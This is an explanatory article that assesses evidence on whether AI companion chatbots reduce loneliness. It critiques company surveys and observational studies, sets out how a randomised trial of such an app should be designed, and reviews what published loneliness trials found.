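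Broadbent and colleagues, including Intuition Robotics staff, report a lower figure from what appears to be the same survey, in which 80% agreed or strongly agreed that they were less lonely with the robot. Intuition Robotics probably reached 95.9% by also counting milder answers. Including milder answers also raises the quality-of-life figure, from the 74% who said "better" or "very much better" to 90% when "somewhat better" is added.

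The question's wording matters as much as the percentage. It is about how people feel when the robot is with them, which is closer to momentary loneliness than to lasting loneliness. It also relies on users' own judgment of the robot's effect instead of comparing their loneliness scores from before and after they received it. The robot itself delivered the questionnaire, and many early users had come to regard ElliQ as a friend, which may have made their answers more favorable.

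The response rate was 62%, which is respectable for a customer survey. But respondents had used the robot on more days than non-respondents. If none of the 105 people who didn't respond felt less lonely, the figure would fall from 80% of respondents to about 50% of everyone invited. The true figure is probably between the two. Neither figure includes people who gave up on ElliQ in the first month.

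The word "randomized" has added to the confusion, because nobody randomly assigned people to have an ElliQ or go without. Andruszkiewicz refers to "a randomized group of users", meaning the people who received the questionnaire. Demaitre mentions "randomized controls", which do not appear in the published paper. Broadbent told Demaitre that the next step would be a randomised trial in which half the participants got ElliQ and half got something else.

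Intuition Robotics could fairly say that four in five users who answered its survey agreed they felt less lonely with ElliQ beside them. New York could make a similar claim about its 107 participants if it published the question and the full range of answers. The programme might be able to support a stronger claim, because its screening interviews already include questions about loneliness, such as how often applicants feel that no one really knows them well. Repeating these questions after six months would measure change directly, though regression to the mean would still inflate the result unless the Office also questioned people on a waiting list.

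### Larger studies and unfavourable results

Researchers independent of the companies have produced stronger observational studies, and most of their findings are less favourable to companion AI. These findings call for the same caution, because if lonely people turn to chatbots for company, users will be lonelier than non-users even if the chatbots help a little.

Zhang and colleagues surveyed Character.AI users and found that those who named companionship as their main reason for using chatbots scored roughly half a standard deviation lower on wellbeing than other users (coefficient −0.48, 95% confidence interval −0.70 to −0.25). The gap was wider among those who used chatbots intensively or shared more personal information with them. Because the researchers measured everything at one point in time, the survey cannot show whether using chatbots for companionship lowered wellbeing. Unhappy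 people with few friends may be more likely to look for a companion, and respondents with smaller social networks were somewhat more likely to use chatbots mainly for companionship.

Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) goes beyond the evidence from Zhang and colleagues' survey. The headline suggests that companions do particular damage to people with little support. Zhang and colleagues found lower wellbeing among people with small social networks, but no evidence that using AI for companionship changed the link between network size and wellbeing. A single survey also can't show that companions made users lonelier.

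Following the same people for a year lets researchers see which change came first. In *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, Folk and Dunn (2026) surveyed more than 2,000 adults in the United Kingdom, the United States, Canada and Australia up to four times over 12 months. Hedrih (2026) reports in *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* that at each survey, between 26% and 30% had used chatbots socially in the previous four months, for example for regular conversation or advice on life decisions.

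Folk and Dunn found that people who felt more emotionally isolated tended to use chatbots more four months later, and that people who increased their use tended to feel more isolated at the following survey. But they measured isolation with a single question. When they used a broader and more stable measure of social connection, less connected people still tended to use chatbots more later, but chatbot use did not significantly predict less connection later.

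The design makes it less likely that loneliness alone explains the results. Folk and Dunn also asked about events such as break-ups and house moves, which could have increased both loneliness and chatbot use. They could not rule out every other explanation. For example, slowly worsening depression might lead someone to talk to a chatbot in March and feel cut off in July. Attrition is also a concern, since only 979 of the 2,149 participants completed all four surveys.

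Folk and Dunn call their analysis exploratory and urge caution. Dunn was similarly careful in the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*, where she said that AI companionship could "potentially exacerbate" loneliness. But The Star claimed in the headline of *Lonely?* (2026) that a chatbot "will just make you lonelier". The newspaper deserves criticism for announcing a harm on evidence this mixed, as a company would for advertising a benefit.

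If chatbots harm wellbeing, one possible reason is that time with them replaces time with people. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues tested this in *Living with AI Companions* (2026), which surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users between September 2024 and May 2026, including 439 who answered a second survey about 12 months after their first. People who used chatbots more intensively at the second survey spent less time with others in person (a coefficient of −0.17), and people who spent more time with others had higher wellbeing (about 0.14). Multiplying the two gives an indirect link of about −0.02. On a wellbeing scale with a standard deviation of 10, someone whose use was one standard deviation above average would be expected to score about a fifth of a point lower through this link.

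The effect is tiny, and its direction is uncertain. The researchers measured chatbot use, time with other people and wellbeing all at the second survey, so people who had become unhappy for some other reason might have stopped seeing friends and started chatting more. Use at the first survey did not directly predict wellbeing a year later after the researchers controlled for earlier wellbeing and later use. The result is consistent with the displacement explanation but gives it little support.

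*Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) bases its main analysis on Reddit posts rather than questionnaires. The researchers identified 3,451 Replika users from phrases such as "my Replika" and collected their posts from the year before and the year after each person first posted in a Replika forum. They matched these users with similar people in three comparison groups: users of general chatbots such as ChatGPT, users of voice assistants such as Alexa, and people who did not post about AI assistants.

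This is a quasi-experiment, in which researchers try to imitate a trial without assigning people to groups. The main calculation is a difference in differences. Suppose, with invented figures, that the share of posts mentioning loneliness rises from 2% to 3% among Replika users and from 2% to 2.2% among the comparison group. The estimated effect is 1 − 0.2 = 0.8 percentage points. This method removes any fixed difference between the groups and any trend that affects both equally.

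Replika users expressed more grief and wrote more about other people, but their language also showed more signs of loneliness, depression and suicidal thinking. Yuan and colleagues treat the expression of grief as a possible benefit. But the method fails if another event, such as a bereavement, happened around the time people started posting about Replika, and such an event might be why they wanted a companion. Joining a forum where others discuss loneliness could also change what people write without changing how they feel. Users who post about "my Replika" are also probably more attached to it than most users.

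A similar caution applies within randomised trials. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a four-week experiment in which heavier use was linked to worse outcomes. That link is observational, because the researchers did not randomly assign how much each participant used the chatbot.

### Claims this evidence can back

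Surveys and logs are good evidence, and sometimes the best available, for claims about what users do and what they think of the product. A company does not need a trial to show that most of its customers are over 65 or that they like the app.

| Evidence | Claim it can support | Claim it cannot support |
|---|---|---|
| Survey of current users | "Most users who answered our survey enjoy talking to the app" | "The app reduces loneliness" |
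| Activity logs | "Half of our users chat every day" | "Users benefit from chatting every day" |
| Users' loneliness scores before and after a month | "Average scores were 3 points lower after a month" | "The app lowered scores by 3 points" |
| App-store reviews | "Some reviewers say they feel less alone" | "The app usually makes people feel less alone" |

High use is especially easy to mistake for benefit. According to WAMC, the average ElliQ user interacted with the robot 37 times a day, and more than half of those interactions were purely for companionship. This is strong evidence that people wanted the company, but the usage figures would look much the same whether their lasting loneliness was falling, stable or getting worse.

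Users can also be more satisfied with an AI companion without being much less lonely. Sahandi and Banks (2026), in *Self-Expansion Through AI*, analysed a survey of 467 US and UK adults who talk to AI socially, and sorted them into five groups, from those who treated it mainly as a tool to those with an intimate bond. People in the closer groups felt much more cared for and connected in the relationship, but the groups differed only weakly in loneliness. A company with data like these could say that many users feel cared for, but it would need other evidence to say that they become less lonely.

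Even an accurate survey figure can be deceptive in an advert. "80% of users say they feel less lonely" is literally a statement about opinions, but most readers will conclude that the app reduces loneliness, and under the FTC's net-impression test the seller needs evidence for that meaning too. Stating the number of respondents and the response rate is more honest, but it doesn't make up for the lack of a control group. A seller with only survey data is safer claiming "Nine in ten users who answered our survey enjoy their conversations", provided that the rest of the advert doesn't present enjoyment as a cure.

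Observational evidence can also help a company decide when to warn people. Suicide attempts are too rare for a trial of a few hundred people to reveal much about them, so the company may have to rely on complaints, chat logs and large surveys to notice a problem. It doesn't need proof that its product caused harm before it investigates several reports of users in crisis or tells new users what it has found.

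## Designing a trial that can test the claim

A randomised controlled trial can supply the fair comparison that user surveys lack, but its result depends on its design. A useless app can look effective if the control group is weak, and a trial with too few participants can miss a real benefit. A company that wants to advertise "reduces loneliness" should therefore settle the design before it recruits anyone.

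### Whom to recruit

The participants should resemble the people who will see the advert. If the app is for lonely adults, the trial should enrol lonely adults, who also have more room to improve than people who already score low on a loneliness scale. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) assigned 183 people either to chat with Replika or to play word games for at least ten minutes a day over three weeks. They recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and did not require anyone to be lonely, so their results are weak evidence about lonely customers.

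Tang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) were stricter about whom they admitted in *Behavioral Activation and Mindfulness Interventions in Reducing Loneliness and Improving Well-Being*. They tested two courses of telephone sessions for older people in Hong Kong, one on planning rewarding activities and one on mindfulness, and admitted only people who scored at least 6 on the three-question UCLA loneliness scale. They had to screen 4,152 people to enrol 1,151. They also excluded anyone with a psychiatric disorder or recent suicidal thoughts. That is a sensible precaution, but a company that copies it can't assume that its results apply to users with those problems. Replika's internal research suggests that such people may be among its heaviest users.

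Existing customers make poor participants, because they have already decided that they like the product.

### What to measure, and when

An unqualified promise to reduce loneliness suggests a lasting change, so the main outcome should be a loneliness questionnaire, not a slider that people move after each chat. In *Research on the measurement of loneliness* (2025), written for the UK government, the consultancy Alma Economics reviewed 50 studies of loneliness programmes. Most used the full UCLA scale, its three-question version or the De Jong Gierveld scale. Alma Economics found no evidence on which of these best detects change in a person over time, but the researchers and practitioners it interviewed thought longer questionnaires were better at this, though harder to use.

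The full UCLA scale is probably the safest choice. Its 20 questions can show gradual change, while the three-question version has only seven possible scores. *Measuring loneliness*, which compares the two, notes that few earlier studies had done so directly. *Opposing Association of Situational and Chronic Loneliness with Interpersonal Distance* says researchers often use the full scale to measure chronic, trait-like loneliness, so its scores may change slowly. That suits a claim about lasting change, but a two-week trial could miss a real effect.

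A short trial can also overstate a product's benefits, because some of the early benefit may come from novelty. Guingrich and Graziano's trial lasted 21 days and Fang and colleagues' chatbot experiment lasted 28, so neither could show what happens when the novelty wears off. A short trial can also miss effects that appear late. Dutcher, Brown and colleagues (2025), in *Mindfulness-based stress reduction and loneliness in older adults*, compared an eight-week mindfulness course with a waiting list and found no difference in loneliness when the course ended, but did find one six months later.

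Three months seems a reasonable minimum for an unqualified claim, with extra measurements at one month and six months. If the advert promises results in two weeks, the researchers should also measure loneliness at two weeks.

### Why waiting lists flatter a treatment

Waiting lists are cheap to run and make recruitment easy. They also control for the improvement that would have happened anyway, which can be considerable. *Placebo Effects in Psychotherapy* cites an estimate that spontaneous change accounts for about 35% of the apparent treatment effect in depression. But being on a waiting list may also cause people to improve less than they otherwise would.

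The best evidence comes from trials of talking treatments for depression. Cuijpers, Miguel and colleagues combined 333 of these trials, with 41,480 participants, in *The overestimation of the effect sizes of psychotherapies for depression* (2024). The average effect size, measured as Hedges' g (Cohen's d with a small correction), was 0.95 in trials that compared the treatment with a waiting list and 0.63 in trials that compared it with the care people ordinarily receive. The gap remained after Cuijpers and colleagues adjusted for other differences between the two sets of trials.

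People who received therapy improved by similar amounts whether the trial compared them with a waiting list or with usual care. In the control groups, people on waiting lists improved by 0.37 standard deviations, and people receiving usual care improved by 0.64. So therapy looked more effective in the waiting-list trials mainly because their control groups improved less.

Part of that difference arises because usual care for depression often includes effective treatment. Lonely people rarely have an equivalent. All the trials involved some human support, so none tested a stand-alone app. But *Exploring the efficacy of psychotherapies for depression*, which ran 4,281 meta-analyses on different selections of trials, likewise found larger effects against waiting lists than against usual care or a placebo that provides only attention. An earlier review described in *Time-Dependent Changes in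 Depressive Symptoms Among Control Participants* found the smallest effects in trials with active controls.

Cunningham, Kypri and McCambridge (2013), in *Exploratory randomized controlled trial evaluating the impact of a waiting list control*, directly tested the effect of being put on a waiting list. They sent 185 problem drinkers in Toronto the same kind of personalised report on their drinking. They told half the participants that the report was the treatment, and the other half that they were on a waiting list and the report was information for the meantime. Four weeks later, 27.6% of the first group and 13.6% of the second were drinking within safe limits.

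That result is only suggestive, because the researchers had not planned to use that measure, and the three they had planned showed no overall difference. However, among people who had already begun to cut down, those told to wait had about six more drinks a week than those told they were being treated. Some people seem to put off changing when they expect help later. Similarly, a lonely man who knows he will get a companion app in March may not join a walking group in January.

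### Choosing a control group

Each control group answers a different question, so the choice decides which advert the result could support.

| Control group | Question the comparison answers | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting list | Is having the app now better than being told to wait? | Waiting may discourage people from helping themselves |
| Journaling | Does the app do more than putting feelings into words? | Some people find writing a chore and stop |
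| Non-companion chatbot | Does companionship add anything to chatting with software? | People may confide in this chatbot too |
| Sham version of the app | Does a particular ingredient, such as memory or warmth, help? | The ingredients left in may also reduce loneliness |
| Contact with a human | Does the app do as well as a person? | The app could lose and still be better than nothing |

A sham version of the app, the nearest equivalent to a dummy pill, has the same look, reminders and daily routine as the real one but lacks the ingredient under test. FDA's *Generative Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Digital Mental Health Medical Devices* (2025) describes sham or active controls of this kind as typical for trials of such devices. They are hard to build for companion AI because nobody knows which ingredient matters. A sham chatbot that replies politely at any hour may provide much of the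 company that the real one does.

Tang and colleagues used human contact as their control. Volunteers phoned the control participants as often as the others, but only chatted about topics such as the news or holidays and taught no skills. A companion app that outperformed calls like these would have strong evidence behind it. A claim that the app is "as good as" a call needs a different kind of trial, in which the researchers decide beforehand how much worse the app can do and still count as equal.

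Dutcher and colleagues' second trial illustrates the difficulty with strong controls. They compared the mindfulness course with a health course of the same length that covered exercise, diet and music. Loneliness fell in both groups, by similar amounts. Perhaps both courses worked, possibly because both brought people together in a group. But the researchers had recruited people who were lonely at the time, so regression to the mean could explain some or all of the fall. Without a third group that took no course, there is no way to tell. (It would also be wrong to conclude that mindfulness works against a waiting list but fails against an active control, because the first trial's participants were much less lonely at the start.)

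A trial that only compares versions of the same product also can't show whether using the product improves wellbeing. Fang and colleagues assigned all 981 participants to some form of ChatGPT. Average loneliness fell slightly over the four weeks, but no group went without a chatbot, so the researchers acknowledge that the holidays or the season could have caused the fall.

The best design for testing the claim "reduces loneliness" has three groups: one uses the app, one does a comparison activity such as journaling (an active control), and one carries on as usual with no promise of the app later. Comparing the app with life as usual matches what most buyers will take the claim to mean. Comparing it with journaling shows whether the benefit comes from more than attention and a daily routine. A company that can afford only two groups should compare the app with the active control, because an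 advantage over a group that got nothing has too many other possible explanations.

### Expectation

A drug trial can be blinded, so that neither the patients nor the doctors know who is taking the real pill. This is rarely possible with a chatbot, because people can see whether they are talking to a companion or writing in a diary. Having independent staff collect the answers doesn't solve the problem. In Tang and colleagues' trial, the assessors did not know which calls each person had received, but the participants did, and they were rating their own loneliness.

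Expecting an app to help may make people feel better, or they may feel no different but answer more favourably. Even a small effect of either kind can distort a trial. On the 20-question UCLA Loneliness Scale, marking two answers one step lower reduces the total by 2 points. With a standard deviation of 10, that is an effect size of 0.2, about what a real loneliness programme typically achieves.

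Researchers can reduce the problem by hiding their hypothesis from participants. They can advertise "a study of daily digital activities" and tell each group, truthfully, that its activity might help. Tang and colleagues kept participants unaware of the study's hypotheses and of what the other groups' calls contained. Researchers can also ask people outside the trial, before it starts, how much they expect each activity to help. Crosswords are a poor control if most people expect them to do nothing for loneliness but expect a companion app to reduce it.

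Researchers can easily measure expectation, ideally after participants learn which activity they will do but before they start it. They can ask "How much less lonely do you expect this to make you?", answered from 0 to 100%. The Credibility/Expectancy Questionnaire, a standard set of six questions, also covers how logical the treatment seems. If both groups expect the same benefit, expectation is unlikely to explain a later difference between them. If the app group expects much more, statistical adjustment can help only a little, because the researchers randomized the activities but not the expectations. At the end of the trial, researchers can also ask participants what they think it was testing.

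### How many people

A trial with too few participants will often miss a real effect. The chance of detecting an effect that exists is called power, and researchers usually aim for 80%. For two groups of equal size, the number needed in each is approximately:

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.842)² / d²

The 1.96 comes from the usual two-sided 5% test, which allows a 5% chance of declaring a difference, in either direction, when there is none. The 0.842 comes from the 80% power, and d is the effect size the trial should be able to detect.

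For loneliness, 0.2 is a realistic effect size. *A randomised controlled trial of the Nextdoor Kind Challenge*, the plan for a trial of neighbourly acts of kindness, cites a meta-analysis in which loneliness programmes had an average effect of 0.198. Putting 0.2 into the formula gives 15.70 / 0.04, or 393 people per group after rounding up. An effect of 0.5 would need only 63 per group, but a company that plans for 0.5 is assuming that its app works more than twice as well as the average programme.

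These are the numbers of participants who must finish the trial. If 20% are likely to drop out, the company should recruit 492 per group (393 / 0.8). The allowance can be much larger. In *Evaluation design for a complex intervention program targeting loneliness*, Dutch researchers raised their target from 930 to 1,350 because they expected only 70% of people to respond.

Measuring everyone's loneliness at the start can make a trial cheaper by reducing the number of participants it needs. If researchers adjust for starting scores, and those scores have a correlation of r with the final ones, the required number is multiplied by 1 − r². A correlation of 0.7 reduces it from 393 to about 201 per group. Over longer periods the correlation is usually weaker, so the reduction is smaller.

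The formula also helps judge a finished trial. In Guingrich and Graziano's trial, 78 people finished in the Replika group and 77 in the word-game group. That gave the trial 80% power only for effects of about 0.45 standard deviations or more. If the true effect was 0.2, the trial had roughly a one-in-four chance of detecting it. The lack of a significant difference in loneliness therefore doesn't show that Replika had no effect.

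### People who drop out

Intention-to-treat analysis counts everyone in the group to which chance assigned them, including people who deleted the app on the second day. This can seem unfair to the product, but leaving them out undoes the benefit of random assignment. Take an invented trial of an app that has no effect:

- Each group has 100 people. In both, 50 become 4 points less lonely and 50 become 4 points lonelier, so the average change is zero.
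- In the app group, 20 of the people who feel worse blame the app and quit.
- Of the 80 who remain, 50 improved and 30 got worse, so their average improvement is (50 × 4 − 30 × 4) / 80 = 1 point.

Attrition alone can make an app appear to reduce loneliness by a point. Researchers should therefore keep sending questionnaires to people who stop using the app, because data go missing only when people leave the trial.

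Guingrich and Graziano analysed only the 85% who finished. Leaving out the rest probably did limited damage, since about 12 people left the Replika group and 16 left the word-game group. By 12 months, Tang and colleagues had lost 59% of the activity-planning group, 70% of the mindfulness group and 50% of the befriending group, partly because Covid restrictions disrupted the training of the mindfulness volunteers. They still included everyone who had been assigned, using a statistical model that estimates results from the answers people did give. Such models rely on assumptions about the people who left, and the result depends heavily on those assumptions when more than half have gone.

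One useful check is to assume that people in the app group whose outcomes are missing did worse than the model predicts, first by 1 point, then by 2, then by 3. If the benefit disappears at 1 point, the evidence for it is weak.

### What to register in advance

A trial that measures ten unrelated outcomes has about a 40% chance (1 − 0.95¹⁰) of finding at least one "significant" difference by chance. A company could then advertise that result. To prevent this, researchers should publish their plan in a public registry before the first person joins. The plan should name one main outcome, when they will measure it, the comparison, the number of participants and how they will handle missing answers.

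If a trial must have several main outcomes, each needs a stricter test for statistical significance. Tang and colleagues made four main comparisons, using two loneliness questionnaires for each of two types of call, and applied the Holm–Bonferroni method. Under this method, the smallest p-value (the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the treatment did nothing) must be below 0.05 / 4, the next below 0.05 / 3, and so on.

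A registered method can still be a poor one, because registration shows only that researchers chose it before seeing the results. Guingrich and Graziano registered their decision to analyse only participants who finished, but it was still a weakness. A trial may also have been designed for another purpose. Dutcher and colleagues' first trial was originally about how mindfulness affects antibodies, and its sample size was set for that question.

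### The smallest change that matters

A statistically significant difference can be too small for anyone to notice, so the plan should also state the smallest change that would matter to participants. Researchers can work this out by asking people whether they feel better. *How much change is enough?*, a study of depression in UK primary care, compared the fall in scores among patients who reported "feeling better" with the fall among those who reported "feeling the same". A company could do the same with lonely people before its main trial.

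Researchers have no agreed threshold for a meaningful fall in loneliness. Tang and colleagues decided in advance that a fall of 2.86 points on the 20-to-80 UCLA scale would be meaningful. *Telepresence Robot Intervention to Reduce Loneliness and Social Isolation in Older Adults*, the plan for a study of video-calling robots, uses a fall of 15%, which is 7.5 points for someone who starts at 50.

A person's score can also change because of measurement error. *Predictors and moderators of outcome of ICBT for loneliness*, an analysis of an online therapy trial, counts people as reliably improved only if their score falls by more than error could easily explain, which is between 2.7 and 2.9 points on a nine-question UCLA scale. The same calculation gives almost 9 points for the 20-question scale, assuming a standard deviation of 10 and similar reliability. One person's 3-point fall on the 20-question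 scale may therefore be noise, although an average across hundreds of people is far more precise.

Tang and colleagues' results show why the threshold matters. Both types of call reduced UCLA scores by about 0.7 points more than befriending did. The difference was statistically significant, but the effect size was 0.11 and the average gain was a quarter of their own threshold of 2.86 points. They also reported effects of 0.35 and 0.43 among participants who had improved by at least that much. Those larger figures can't support a claim, because selecting people who improved guarantees a good result. Reporting the share of each whole group that reached the threshold would be fairer.

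The spread of scores also affects how many points an effect size represents. Tang and colleagues' participants were all lonely, so their scores were close together, with a standard deviation of about 7. In such a group, an effect size of 0.2 is only about 1.5 points. A company could therefore run a large, careful trial and find the typical effect for a loneliness programme, yet that effect could be too small for users to notice.

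### Problems specific to chatbots

Participants in chatbot trials often use the product because researchers pay or tell them to. Guingrich and Graziano paid $110 for completing the study, plus up to $10 a week for daily use, which they verified with screenshots. Participants did their activity on an average of 6.6 days a week. Fang and colleagues asked participants for at least five minutes a day, and they averaged 5.3 minutes. Such trials test what happens when people use a chatbot on a schedule, whereas customers can ignore it or talk to it for hours.

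If only 30% of buyers use an app every day, and it has an effect of 0.2 on them and none on the rest, the average effect among buyers is 0.06. Detecting that would take more than 4,000 people per group. A company's two honest options are to give people the app as customers would receive it, paying them only for answering questionnaires, or to limit the claim to people who use the app daily.

People in the control group may also be using chatbots. Almost half of Fang and colleagues' participants already used ChatGPT in text form at least a few times a week. If 40% of a control group got the same benefit from another chatbot, a true effect of 0.2 would be measured as 0.12, and the trial would need about 1,091 people per group instead of 393. Researchers can't reasonably forbid people to use ChatGPT for three months, but they can regularly ask both groups how much they use chatbots. They should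 not exclude heavy users from the analysis, because that would make the groups unequal again.

Companies are often involved in the research. Fang and colleagues' article had 11 authors, four of whom worked at OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. The team still published unfavourable findings. Company involvement can be useful, since only the company has full usage records and can keep the software stable during the trial. But a seller has a stake in the result, so it should not control the random assignment, the analysis or the decision to publish. Guingrich and Graziano made their data and code public, so anyone can check the calculations.

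### Judging a finished trial

CONSORT (Consolidated Standards of Reporting Trials) is the main standard for what a published trial report should include, such as how many people left each group and why. CONSORT-AI, from 2020, adds items for trials of AI, including which version of the software people used. CONSORT-EHEALTH, from 2011, covers web and mobile products and includes an item for researchers to explain their relationship to the product. Kwok, Jiang and colleagues (2024) followed another extension, for treatments other than drugs, in *Layperson-Delivered Telephone-Based Behavioral Activation*, an earlier report from the Hong Kong trial. These standards make a trial easier to judge, but a badly designed trial can comply with all of them.

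Few trials will pass every check below. A trial that fails either of the first two cannot support the claim "reduces loneliness", while the remaining checks affect how much confidence the result deserves.

1. Did chance decide who got the app?
2. Does the main outcome match the claim, with a full questionnaire for lasting loneliness?
3. Do the participants resemble the people in the advert's audience?
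4. Did the control group spend similar time on something that it expected to help just as much?
5. Did the researchers register the main outcome, its date and the analysis before anyone joined?
6. Did enough people finish (about 393 per group for an effect of 0.2, or fewer with adjustment for starting scores)?
7. Does the analysis include everyone assigned, and did similar shares leave each group?
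8. Is the average difference between the groups large enough for users to notice?
9. Did participants use the app about as much as customers do, and in the version now on sale?
10. Did the researchers record adverse events in every group?
11. Did someone independent of the seller control the data and the analysis?

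## What the loneliness trials found

Several randomised trials of chatbots and loneliness have produced different results, which may all be right because the researchers measured loneliness at different moments and compared the chatbots with different things. In one set of experiments, adults felt less lonely after fifteen minutes with a chatbot. In another, students who used one for two weeks ended up no less lonely than students who wrote a diary sentence each day. French adults who used one for four weeks ended up lonelier than those who carried on as usual.

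### Fifteen minutes with a chatbot

The most favourable evidence comes from *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues, 2024), a Harvard working paper later published in the *Journal of Consumer Research* (2026). The idea came from an interview with Replika's chief executive and investors, who said that the app made its users less lonely. The researchers tested their own companion, Jessie, built on OpenAI's models, rather than Replika. In each experiment, people rated how lonely they felt at that moment on a 100-point scale, using three statements such as "I feel left out".

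In April 2023 they assigned paid online workers to one of five ways of spending 15 minutes:

| Activity | People analysed | Loneliness before | Loneliness after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatting with the AI companion | 54 | 33.5 | 26.8 | −6.8 |
| Chatting with the same AI, believing it was a person | 32 | 42.7 | 32.8 | −9.9 |
| Chatting with a human stranger | 46 | 38.4 | 31.3 | −7.1 |
| Watching YouTube | 37 | 31.9 | 28.8 | −3.1 |
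| Doing nothing | 58 | 41.2 | 46.1 | +4.9 |

The comparison with doing nothing is convincing. The two groups' changes differ by 11.7 points, and the test statistics in the working paper imply a 95% confidence interval of roughly 7 to 16. Part of that gap exists because the people who did nothing became lonelier. They had to sit for 15 minutes without a phone, a pet or any company, conditions most lonely people don't face on a typical evening.

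The other comparisons are weaker than they look. De Freitas and colleagues conclude that the companion did better than YouTube because loneliness fell significantly in the companion group but not in the YouTube group. That does not show that the difference between the groups was significant. By the same rough calculation, the difference was 3.7 points, with an interval from about −1 to 8, so the two activities may have worked equally well.

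They also describe the companion as "on par" with a human stranger. The difference between the two is a third of a point, but the interval runs from about 6 points in the companion's favour to 7 in the stranger's. An experiment with around 50 people in each group can't show that the two are equal. The stranger was another paid worker typing into the same chat window, so even a precise tie would not show that the chatbot is as good as a friend.

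The team recruited 601 people and excluded 305 of them for failing a comprehension check. These exclusions are less worrying than they would normally be, because most of those people failed because of one confusingly worded question, and the results stayed significant when the researchers put them back in. The second row of the table has a worse problem. Only 37% of the people in that group believed they were talking to a human, and the researchers left out the rest. People who are easily convinced may differ from the others in other ways, so the comparison was no longer randomized.

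### Feeling heard

A larger experiment in May 2024 tested why the conversations helped. De Freitas and colleagues assigned 1,381 people to 15 minutes with one of three chatbots, all running on GPT-4 but with different instructions. The first, Jessie, was caring and friendly. The second would discuss any topic, but in formal language and without responding to emotions. The third could only help with grammar, arithmetic and converting units.

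Loneliness fell by 8.7 points with Jessie and 2.1 with the assistant, and rose by 0.5 with the third and most limited chatbot. The drop with Jessie was 6.6 points larger than with the assistant (interval about 4 to 9, effect size 0.38), and the effect size for Jessie against the most limited chatbot was 0.50. These are good results for a quarter of an hour, and the groups were big enough to make them fairly precise.

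Participants also rated how heard they felt, meaning understood and answered with attention, empathy and respect. Jessie scored 71 out of 100, the assistant 25 and the limited chatbot 12. In a statistical model, feeling heard accounted for most of Jessie's advantage, and the chatbot's apparent competence for much less.

The experiment establishes that the caring instructions made the difference, because participants were assigned at random. It is less certain that feeling heard was the reason. Participants rated how heard they felt at the same time as their loneliness, and people who had just cheered up may have rated the chatbot higher on everything. The comparison assistant was also colder than most commercial ones, so a company could not use this experiment to claim that its companion relieves loneliness better than ChatGPT, which many people find quite sympathetic.

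In the earlier experiments, asking people about loneliness before the chat could have revealed what the researchers hoped to find. A final experiment with 713 people therefore asked only afterwards. Those who had talked to Jessie had an average loneliness score of 25.6, compared with 36.9 for those who had talked to the limited chatbot, an effect size of 0.40. The first questionnaire can't explain this difference, but people could still have reported less loneliness out of politeness to a chatbot that had just been kind to them.

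Together, the experiments support this claim: "Adults who chat with a caring AI companion for 15 minutes feel less lonely straight afterwards than adults who spend the time alone or with an unemotional chatbot." Schoenberger, a journalist, quotes Hermann, a marketing professor, who calls the research the first rigorous evidence of "momentary relief from loneliness". The word "momentary" is important because the supported claim covers only how people feel straight afterwards.

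### A week of daily chats

De Freitas and colleagues also tested whether the relief lasts. In April 2024 they asked one group to talk to Jessie for 15 minutes a day for seven days and to rate their loneliness before and after each chat. This version of Jessie could remember earlier conversations. A control group rated their loneliness once a day without talking to Jessie.

Loneliness fell after every session, from an average of 36.6 to 30.7. Over the week, users scored about 5.5 points lower after chatting than the control group did (interval roughly 1 to 10, effect size about 0.18). The difference was clearly significant on four of the seven days.

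Users seem to have come back the next day about as lonely as if they had never used the chatbot. Adding the 5.5-point gap to their average after chatting puts the control group at about 36, almost exactly the users' average before each chat. Loneliness gradually fell in both groups during the week, which De Freitas and colleagues think may be because daily questions about one's feelings seem caring. In his later review, De Freitas describes the chatbot's effect as acute rather than durable.

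The control group had no activity to match the daily chats, so 15 minutes of any pleasant activity might have produced the same gap. More people dropped out of the chatbot group (23%) than the control group (14%). The main analysis counts only those who finished, but the researchers got similar results when they included the dropouts.

Expectation is harder to rule out as an explanation, because participants who expect to feel better may report that they do. A separate group of 246 people, who only imagined using the chatbot, predicted that each chat would reduce their loneliness by 4.4 points. The actual reduction among users was 5.9 points. De Freitas and colleagues conclude that people underestimate AI companions, but people who had not used the chatbot still expected about three-quarters of the benefit.

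The week-long experiment supports "Each daily chat brought temporary relief from loneliness over a week", with the word "temporary" left in.

### Two to six weeks of use

To find out whether an AI companion reduces lasting loneliness, researchers have to measure loneliness some time after the chat has ended, and preferably compare users with people who did another activity instead of just waiting. Two trials come close to doing this.

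Ruo-Ning Li, Elizabeth Dunn and colleagues recruited 296 students in their first term at university, when many have just left their friends and families. According to the University of British Columbia's account of the trial, *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026), each student spent two weeks texting another first-year student, chatting with a supportive chatbot called Sam, or writing one sentence a day in a journal. They completed the UCLA Loneliness Scale before the trial and again on day 15.

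Only the students who texted each other became less lonely. Sam did no better than the journal. Students in both texting groups sent eight to ten messages a day, according to 404 Media, so low use of Sam doesn't explain the difference. Li told Hepburn, in *Who Reduces Loneliness Better — an AI Chatbot or a Peer?*, that an analysis of about 2,000 daily conversations rated Sam as far more empathetic than the human partners. But the students showed less empathy towards Sam than towards each other. Li suspects that people need to give support as well as receive it. This is plausible, but the trial did not test it.

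After the two weeks, the researchers left the chat rooms open for another week. A third of the human pairs continued, compared with 14% of the students who had Sam and 3% of those with a journal.

De Freitas raises two objections in his review. The human pairs had met briefly in person before they started texting, and it was unclear whether Sam remembered earlier conversations. Li answers the second objection in an interview, saying the team gave Sam a built-in memory so it could return to a topic from several days before. The first still stands. A student who has met her partner knows that he exists and might run into him on campus, so the word "stranger" in the headlines slightly overstates how unfamiliar the partners were.

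But that objection applies only to the comparison between Sam and the human partners. A seller needs to know whether the chatbot worked better than the journal, and nobody in either of those groups had met a partner. If anything, the comparison with the journal favoured Sam, since chatting takes more time than writing a sentence.

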